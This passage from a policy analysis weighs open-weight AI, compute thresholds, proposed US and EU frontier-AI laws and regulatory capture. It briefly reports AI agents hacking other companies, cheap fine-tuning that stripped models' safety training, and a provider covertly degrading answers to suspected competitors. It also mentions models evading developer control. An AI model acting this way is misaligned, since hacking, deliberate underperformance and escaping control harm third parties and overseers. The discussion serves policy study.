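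Regulating only the largest training runs would not require exhaustive monitoring, because a state could watch large data centres and leave homes alone. If a good gaming chip can sustain 30 trillion useful operations a second, about 100,000 of them would have to run without a break for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if slow home connections caused no delay. A project that recruits 100,000 volunteers has to advertise, so the police could find it without inspecting anyone's computer.

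Howard's objection becomes stronger if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that training keeps getting cheaper. A training run that needs 100,000 gaming chips may later need 10,000, and then 1,000, so the state would have to watch more and more people.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would keep open weights and put the controls in the hardware. He argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples are evidence that people evade restrictions, but neither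 involves a ban on open weights or shows that evasion cancels out the benefit of restrictions. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in some cases.

Gomes proposes three rules for new AI chips. Each chip would keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold. It would tie the most capable models to approved installations, so that nobody could copy them without permission. It would also report regularly to an oversight authority, which would limit what the chip could do if it failed to report. Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the second would. A frontier model that runs only on approved installations is no longer open in the sense Howard cares about, even if anyone can download the file.

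Gomes acknowledges that governments could use such controls to watch legitimate research, hold back commercial competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. He would require several parties to agree before anyone could shut off a chip, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, give civil society groups seats on the oversight body, and make the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. These safeguards would make it harder for any one government to abuse the controls, but they would help much less if most of the governments involved wanted to abuse them in the same way.

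### Patel's warning about vague powers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries more about what a government could call a violation than about how it would detect one. In March 2026, after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, he argued in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. A government could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. It could even ban models with a sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that a model that may refuse an order poses an autonomy risk.

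He cites as a precedent the Patriot Act of 2001, which let US agencies collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting the records of nearly every phone call in the country, arguing that some might prove useful later. Secret courts approved the programme for years.

Patel also pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with two laws unrelated to AI safety, one meant to keep Chinese components out of military hardware and the other to keep factories running during the Korean War. In June 2026 the government used export controls, another existing power, against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, the company had to withdraw both models worldwide.

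These cases support Patel's view that governments will stretch whatever powers they have. They also show that a government can coerce an AI company without any safety regulator, so blocking AI regulation would not protect the companies. A new regulator could add a great deal to this power if it had to approve every model and could define the risks as it liked, but it would add much less if the law named particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and let developers appeal to a court.

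Supporters of regulation make a similar distinction. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, compares regulation to letting a fire chief close streets for public safety. Someone who supports that power can still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes. The analogy answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but it does not fully answer Patel, who doubts that anyone can design a power that a bad chief could not use.

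Patel does not claim that spreading AI widely would solve the problem. Wide distribution can stop a company from monopolising AI but still help a state watch its citizens. He estimated that using AI to monitor all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) and a million tokens cost 10 cents. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year. A government would not need the best closed model, because an open-weight model would be good enough a year or so later.

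Patel also concedes that regulation could help companies take precautions that none of them could manage alone. He would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses, such as AI surveillance. He proposes this because he expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry. He agrees that if a single company gained an insurmountable lead and could take over the world, leaving that power in private hands would be unacceptable.

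### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg expects more from wide distribution than Patel does. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, he writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong. If everyone has one, he argues, courts will be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation. He applies the same reasoning to security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone has one, people will use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

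The lawyer is a convincing example because a court already has the features that make competition safe. Each side hears the other's case, a judge applies the same rules to both, and the loser can usually appeal. Many uses of AI have no judge or opposing side. For example, a person who designs a virus does not have to defend the design against an equally able opponent before releasing it.

The AI lawyers may not be equal either. Zuckerberg says that Meta will offer free versions and auction extra computing power. A company could then buy a thousand times as much computing power for its lawyer as a tenant could. The tenant might still be better off than today, when many people have no lawyer, but the balance of power would depend on money as well as access.

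Using Meta's agents also differs from possessing a model. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and long-standing advocate of decentralised AI, raised this objection on the day the essay appeared, distinguishing a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system (Shimabukuro, 2026). If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licence, users may be equal to one another, but Meta would still have power over them all. In Howard's terms they are have-nots, because they have only the restricted service. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, had already warned that the growing secrecy of companies including OpenAI and Meta could lead to "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta cannot look into, and says the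 company will resume releasing some open models. Only the open models would let users keep the technology if they left Meta's service.

His security example is also weak because it assumes that each AI system does what its owner wants. More AI systems mean more defenders, but also more systems that can go wrong. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that his essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

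### Attack and defence in software and biology

Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, giving everyone the same model would be safe only where defence can keep up with attack. In software, defence has a good chance of keeping up. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and a model can find 90 of them. If the developers use the model first and repair what it finds, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. If the developers have only a weaker model that finds 60 of those flaws, an attacker with the stronger model can find the other 30. Developers can also send each repair to every user at almost no cost.

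Restricting access can weaken security. The programmer antirez complains that maintainers of open-source software, on which much of the internet depends, find fewer bugs than they could when they are outside the AI companies' security programmes. Attackers, meanwhile, can retrain open-weight models to find bugs. He thinks no company should be the sole judge of its own models' safety, and wants an international body of experts that governments recognise. He does not conclude that developers should release everything.

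The favourable result in the example depends on timing. If the software's developers and the attacker get the model on the same day, the attacker may exploit a flaw before the developers fix it. Many users also install fixes late, and some old devices never receive them. An attacker who retrains the model or spends more on computing may also find flaws that the developers missed.

Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power than attackers and, in some cases, better models. He compares them to police and soldiers, who have more weapons than criminals. But then safety depends on defenders having an advantage, which equal access does not give them. Equal access also does little for a small hospital or charity, which may face criminals with more money and skill than its own staff.

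Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because human bodies can't be updated like software. When a new virus appears, scientists have to detect it and then develop and test a vaccine, which has to be manufactured and delivered to billions of people. AI may greatly speed up vaccine design, but the virus would keep spreading during trials and manufacturing. An attacker may need to succeed only once. Giving every laboratory in the world the same model as the attacker would help laboratories respond but would not make their response immediate.

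Zuckerberg treats the biological risk with more caution than the others. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He proposes faster approval of new treatments and tighter control of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier to regulate than knowledge. Both would help whether or not developers publish their weights. But they protect people only if governments adopt them before models become dangerous, and he would change strategy only once harmful cases began to appear.

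Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post gives the best argument for waiting. He notes that Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents shows a median of zero deaths for attacks by non-state groups, and that the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments into acting before a large one became possible. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack first, but he thinks a wave of hacking would raise the alarm anyway.

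His argument has another gap. A government can respond to a small attack by banning new releases, but people will still have the models already released. If the model that helped with the small attack could, after some retraining, help with a much larger one, the ban would come too late. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the models in circulation when the first warning comes are still far too weak to help with the worst attacks.

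### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He believes that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understands why people who share this belief want to centralise access. He also rejects the idea of openness at all costs. Anthropic had recently adopted a policy of silently giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI, and reversed it after criticism. Konwinski thinks the main problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

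Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from different institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, advanced models and technical staff, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He argues that this would make AI safer because medicine, aviation and engineering progressed when capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez likewise reject a choice between a few dominant labs and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight.

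A commons would not give everyone equal power, and Konwinski admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes limited resources would push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook. A more certain benefit of the commons is that outsiders could check the companies' claims, so independent experts with good equipment would reduce the concentration of power even if they never built the best model.

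His historical example is less persuasive. The internet stayed open because its designers published protocols that anyone could use, and he wants AI's designers to make the same choice. But a protocol costs almost nothing to adopt, while a frontier model costs billions to train. The commons would also restrict access, because it would have to decide who may use its computers and whether to publish a model that it had found dangerous in its own tests. Still, a public institution could be more open about who gets access, and people would have more than one place to seek it.

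### Regulating use instead of development

Howard would regulate how AI models are used instead of restricting their development. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone uses it. Whoever causes harm with a model would be liable, as with any other tool. Hospitals and other high-risk users would face special rules, an approach he found in the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Developers would disclose how they built a model and what data they used, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases pass an audit first.

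Howard would also protect the places where AI could do physical damage. If a laboratory machine that prints DNA could make a dangerous virus, he would rather secure all those machines than restrict all the world's computers. This is a good idea, and it resembles Zuckerberg's plan to control materials. Howard adds that AI could help identify the weak points, because an AI system must be able to identify one to exploit it. But identifying a weak point can take minutes and securing every machine can take years, so an attacker might still exploit it before the machines are secured.

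The claim that development harms nobody is harder to defend now that developers test models as agents that can act on computers. A model can do harm before its developer offers it to customers, as the OpenAI agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Howard could say that running a test counts as use, and the law could treat it that way. But a rule about use would then have to cover what happens inside the developer's laboratory, which is much of what supporters of regulating development want.

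Rules about use also depend on finding the user, and open weights cause the most difficulty here. The operator of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, correct a fault or withdraw the model altogether. Toh and Jain point out that the operator loses these powers over any downloaded copy. Testing the original model for safety also reveals little about altered versions. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of one large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200. The law can still punish a criminal who used the altered model, if the police can identify one, but it cannot take the model back from everybody else.

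Gomes answers that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with only ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Toh and Jain accept this kind of evidence but draw a different conclusion, because a provider can notice the attack and close the account, while nobody can do that to a downloaded copy. They are right if the company is watching. The difference also matters less for a weak model than for one that could help kill thousands of people.

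By November 2026, some open-weight developers had accepted much of the case for caution but not permanent restriction. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power beyond a few firms and countries among the benefits of open weights, but say that developers must prepare for the worst version of a model that a skilled, well-funded user could make. They compare what that version enables with what people can already do using other tools, since a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. They would publish the weights if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone has stripped the safeguards. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, they would release the model gradually or to selected users, and if it crosses a red line, they would withhold the model.

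Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model gradually in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access through the company's service, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. In software, a delay like this could give defenders enough of a head start, and everyone would still get the weights eventually. In biology, defenders might need a head start of years, and few developers would wait that long while competitors published. Gradual release also lets the developer decide who gets the model first and when everyone else gets it, the kind of power Howard did not want any company to have.

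## What the rules require, and of whom

Z.AI itself decided who would get GLM-5.3 first. A safety law's requirements and scope determine whether it would take such decisions away from developers or leave only the largest companies able to make them. Most safety laws in force require developers to publish information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a developer assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe.

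Three bills in the US Congress would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

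| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Disclosure; above the line, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Exempt from some paperwork below the line, but not above it |
| US executive order (2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | No exemption and no ban |
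| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits; no release at unreasonable risk | Developer also responsible for most modified copies |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Disclosure and incident reports | Same duties as closed models |
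| New York RAISE Act (as amended, in effect from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Disclosure and faster incident reports | Same duties as closed models |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with three tiers of developers by revenue and AI spending | Disclosure, then audits, then regular checks by licensed verifiers; emergency orders | Publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |
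| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | The most advanced models | Approval before release | A refusal would keep the weights private |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, late 2026) | Frontier models | Government testing against federal standards before use | A failed test could prevent publication |

### The disclosure laws

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. European Commission guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption,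 and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Developers of open-weight models without systemic risk do not have to produce the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption applies only if the licence is free and open. A licence that bars some users or uses does not qualify, even if anyone can download the weights.

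President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that the Pentagon later threatened to use against Anthropic. The order required companies to report what they were training and the results of their safety tests, but gave officials no new power to forbid a release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers of frontier models must provide a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Both must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per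 violation.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. One remaining difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a law of the same general type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

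The capture argument is weak against laws like these. An official who receives a report cannot block the developer, so newcomers do not need anyone's permission. The smaller developers have to disclose little more than what companies already publish when they launch a product. Published frameworks may help newcomers, who can copy what the leading companies have worked out.

Disclosure laws can still favour established companies if they require everyone to follow those companies' practices. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, most of which the leading companies developed. But each developer would choose how to incorporate them. Disclosure laws may do too little for safety, especially since companies can redact trade secrets, but that wouldn't mean the laws shut out competitors.

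### How much training reaches the thresholds

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Two models of the sizes that Meta released in 2024 show where the lines fall:

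- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. The larger one is at almost four times that threshold but only 38% of the 10^26 threshold in American rules, which it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to cross. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered even the largest open-weight model Meta had released when California's legislature voted on the bill, although it could have covered a successor.

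Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, though the model rivalled leading closed models of its time. The estimate also leaves out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count these stages, so a model can cross their thresholds after its initial training.

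A threshold is thus a more reliable measure of how much a developer invested in training than of how dangerous the model is. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. But because a threshold tracks investment, it can still be a good way to exempt small developers, which partly answers the concern that regulation concentrates power.

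### Why a fixed threshold catches more developers

That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what the Nvidia H100 achieves in a well-run training project. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Suppose also that the price of computation halves every two years. These assumptions illustrate the effect and are not a forecast.

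| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Computation that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 | $17.5 million | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

After six years, a mid-sized company or a well-funded university could cross a fixed compute threshold that once only very rich companies could reach. It might be further behind the leading developers than before, because they would also have bought more computation. Better algorithms also let developers train dangerous models below the threshold, so it can burden developers of unremarkable models while missing dangerous ones.

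SB 1047 addressed the first problem by covering only models that exceeded the compute line and cost more than $100 million to train. In the example, the compute line determines who is covered at first, but after four years a developer could train with almost 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied. The cost test exempts developers with modest budgets however cheap computing becomes. It doesn't address better algorithms, because it can only exempt more models.

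Revenue thresholds protect small businesses in a different way. Under SB 53, a company that crosses 10^26 FLOP has only the short list of duties until it earns more than $500 million a year. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will have to produce the short report, but not the full framework. Inflation lowers the revenue threshold in real terms, but far more slowly than falling chip prices lower the cost of reaching a compute threshold.

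The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a developer has to meet both thresholds, a start-up that had raised $12 billion and spent it on AI, but had only $40 million in revenue, would be in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report with each model and disclose incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an outside audit, however dangerous its model was.

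Legislators can also let officials change the thresholds. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and would let the regulator only raise the thresholds.

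An agency that can only raise thresholds can't gradually extend its rules to hobbyists and universities, which answers one of the critics' main fears. But the same clause requires the agency to consider advances in algorithms, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law. The clause also gives companies just above a threshold a reason to lobby for raising it. If they succeeded, the public would lose some oversight of those companies, though their smaller competitors would be no worse off.

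### What open-weight developers cannot do after release

An open-weight developer can test a model, write a safety framework and publish a report before release as easily as any other developer. It can also report any accidents it hears about. But it loses control of the copies after release, so a law that requires it to monitor, repair or switch off every copy amounts to a ban on releasing the weights of models above the law's threshold.

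The shutdown clause in the version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed did not outlaw open weights, although critics often said that the bill did. The clause required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and shutting down the copies and derivatives that they controlled. An open-weight developer could have complied by turning off its own servers. The critics' objection was fair to the first version of the bill, which defined a shutdown more broadly and left it unclear how far the duty reached.

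The final bill's treatment of derivatives was a greater obstacle. A derivative could be an exact copy, a fine-tuned copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative.

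Responsibility would have passed to the person who fine-tuned the model only if the work used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That computing threshold is nearly the amount used to train the 405-billion-parameter model. Almost all fine-tuning projects would have used less, so the original developer would have had to consider what strangers with several million dollars could do to the model's safeguards.

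SB 1047 would have required only "reasonable care", so a developer could have released the weights if its tests showed that even a modified model added little danger. Tse and colleagues recommend much the same test. But only a closed developer could correct a wrong assessment after release. SB 1047 would therefore have favoured closed models once open ones became capable enough to raise serious concerns. Its supporters could reply that the difference in treatment reflected a real difference in risk.

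The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), announced a bill in Congress that would revive the shutdown idea. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. An open-weight developer could comply only if the duty is limited to the copies it controls, as it was in the final SB 1047.

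The FRONTIER Act does more to accommodate open weights. Its security requirement covers only "nonpublic" weights, and the Act imposes no general duty to recall a model. An emergency order would normally extend to modified versions of the dangerous model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. The government could make a developer take the weights off its website, but the order would not seem to cover a stranger who had already downloaded them and worked alone. This limit protects independent users, and it also shows why supporters of testing want models tested before publication.

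One of the bill's definitions could cause trouble for these users, though, because it adds the compute from original training to that from any later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a university downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends a few hundred dollars adapting it. The adapted model exceeds the threshold. If the university counts as having trained it, it would owe a report whenever it shared a new version, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

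Congress probably does not intend this, and a court might well read the definition more narrowly. SB 53 avoids the problem by covering only developers that themselves used enough computing power to meet the threshold. The European guidelines generally make someone who modifies a model responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Without a similar limit, the FRONTIER Act could discourage small developers who depend on open weights.

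### Testing, approval and emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act's July text would also require large frontier developers to register with the Commerce Department, by filing a statement and paying a fee, before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Registration would be mandatory, as a licence would be, but it would leave officials little discretion to abuse. The statement covers only matters such as the company's name, address, owners and contact details, and the text gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one.

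Under the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. The Secretary would have to consult the department's AI security official but could overrule that person. This would leave the decision to a politician who serves the president, which is what Patel worries about.

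The bill limits what the Secretary may count as a catastrophe. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also need to have done one of a few things the bill names, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Criticism of the president's tariffs would not qualify. The Secretary would also have to describe the danger and state what would end the order. A dishonest official could still exaggerate a danger, but would have to invent a much more specific one than under the vague terms Patel warned about.

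The MONITOR Act is much closer to what Howard and Andreessen feared. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They add that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Under an emergency power, a model can go on sale unless the government has a reason to stop it, whereas licensing keeps it off the market until someone approves it. Delay can therefore harm a developer as much as a refusal, and an official could favour a company by reviewing its rival's model slowly.

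A lack of staff could have the same effect without any favouritism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for federal testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. It concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency provides little safety if developers may release their models while they wait for testing, and it creates the queues that Sacks predicted if they may not.

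The SAFE AI Act would give the government more direct control. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises strong oversight "and due process" and describes the emergency power as targeted. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

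A limit on growth could weaken or strengthen the leading company. If it applied only to models at the frontier, companies behind the leader could catch up. If every developer had to grow at the same limited rate, the leader would keep its position with the government's help. Officials would decide which companies to limit and by how much, and every company would want to influence them. The draft's supporters can reasonably answer that nobody has proposed another way to slow automated AI research without relying on each company's goodwill. But the critics' case is stronger against this limit than against any disclosure law, because the regulator would directly affect which company leads.

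### Who pays the examiners

The capture argument also becomes stronger when companies pay the organisations that assess them. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would assess the developer's safety measures at least every six months and recommend corrections. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The developer would not need the verifier's approval to release a model.

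The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. A verifier that lost one of them as a client might lose most of its income, and the lab could look for a more agreeable verifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

Under the bill, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be unsafe. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers were truly independent and whether new ones could enter the market. But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be strict. The institute suggests that with so few companies to examine, government testing could be faster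 and more independent.

Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, and Amodei endorsed the idea, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Such a body would raise the same problem in another form. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, which examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

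FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Its bylaws reserve board seats for small firms and give public representatives more seats than the industry. A body that depended on five AI companies would have much less protection from control by its members. Those companies would provide most of its budget and probably many of the experts who would judge a new competitor's models.

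Even if they acted in good faith, those experts might require developers to monitor users in order to pass, which would exclude open-weight models. Hassabis's plan would start with voluntary testing, which limits the harm at first. The harm would grow if governments or large customers later refused to use models that had not passed.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk by setting the fees in law, having the government assign examiners, giving open-weight developers seats on the board and letting any developer appeal to a court. These measures would remove the easiest ways for the body's funders to control it, though it would still be open to influence.

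### Amodei's claim about large and small developers

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, largely supports Amodei's claim that the rules his company backs favour smaller competitors. It exempts developers below 10^26 FLOP, places few requirements on frontier developers with modest revenue, and reserves its main duties for companies like Anthropic. In August 2026, Kahn cited a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, 130 times SB 53's $500 million threshold. A fixed compliance cost would still take a larger share of revenue from a company just above that threshold than from Anthropic, but SB 53 does not require such a company to get permission to compete.

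His claim is harder to assess for the rule he called for in July, which would require testing of all sufficiently capable models. A small developer can make a very capable model by distillation or by fine-tuning someone else's weights. Exempting that developer because of its size could let a dangerous model escape testing, but if the law covered it because of the model's capability, Anthropic could no longer say that the rule spared small competitors. Public funding for testing small developers' models would ease this conflict, but would not help a developer whose open-weight model failed the tests.

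According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

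These terms do not fit the accusation that Anthropic wants rules too burdensome for anyone else to meet. Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. He thought the company had put its business interests ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible, but after the criticism the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

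A high bar for government intervention protects small developers too, so the draft is consistent with the part of Amodei's claim that concerns them. It is weaker evidence for the other part, that Anthropic's proposals burden the largest companies, because a company can capture regulation by making it lenient towards itself, and overriding stricter state laws would help it do that. A single national rule would also spare start-ups the expense of following many state laws, which was one of Sacks's complaints.

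Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, drafted in June 2026, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill that grew out of that draft, would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. By December, none of the three federal bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Developers might then face more rules, but a company that captured the federal regulator would still be subject to California and New York law.

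## Statistical studies of regulation and competition in other industries

Strict licensing of frontier AI has no track record, so the best measurements of how such rules affect competition come from other industries. They partly support the critics. A European privacy law briefly increased the market share of the largest web companies, and American approval rules kept new firms out of some medical device markets. But an extra burden on the largest American banks moved business to their rivals.

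### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are expressed as percentages, the index runs from nearly 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a new rule drives out the smallest firm and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 3,580. If the rule instead moves four percentage points of market share from the largest firm to the smallest, the index falls to 2,792. In 2010, US competition authorities set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500.

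Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the index hardly changes when tiny firms disappear. It also stays the same if every firm loses the same proportion of its sales.

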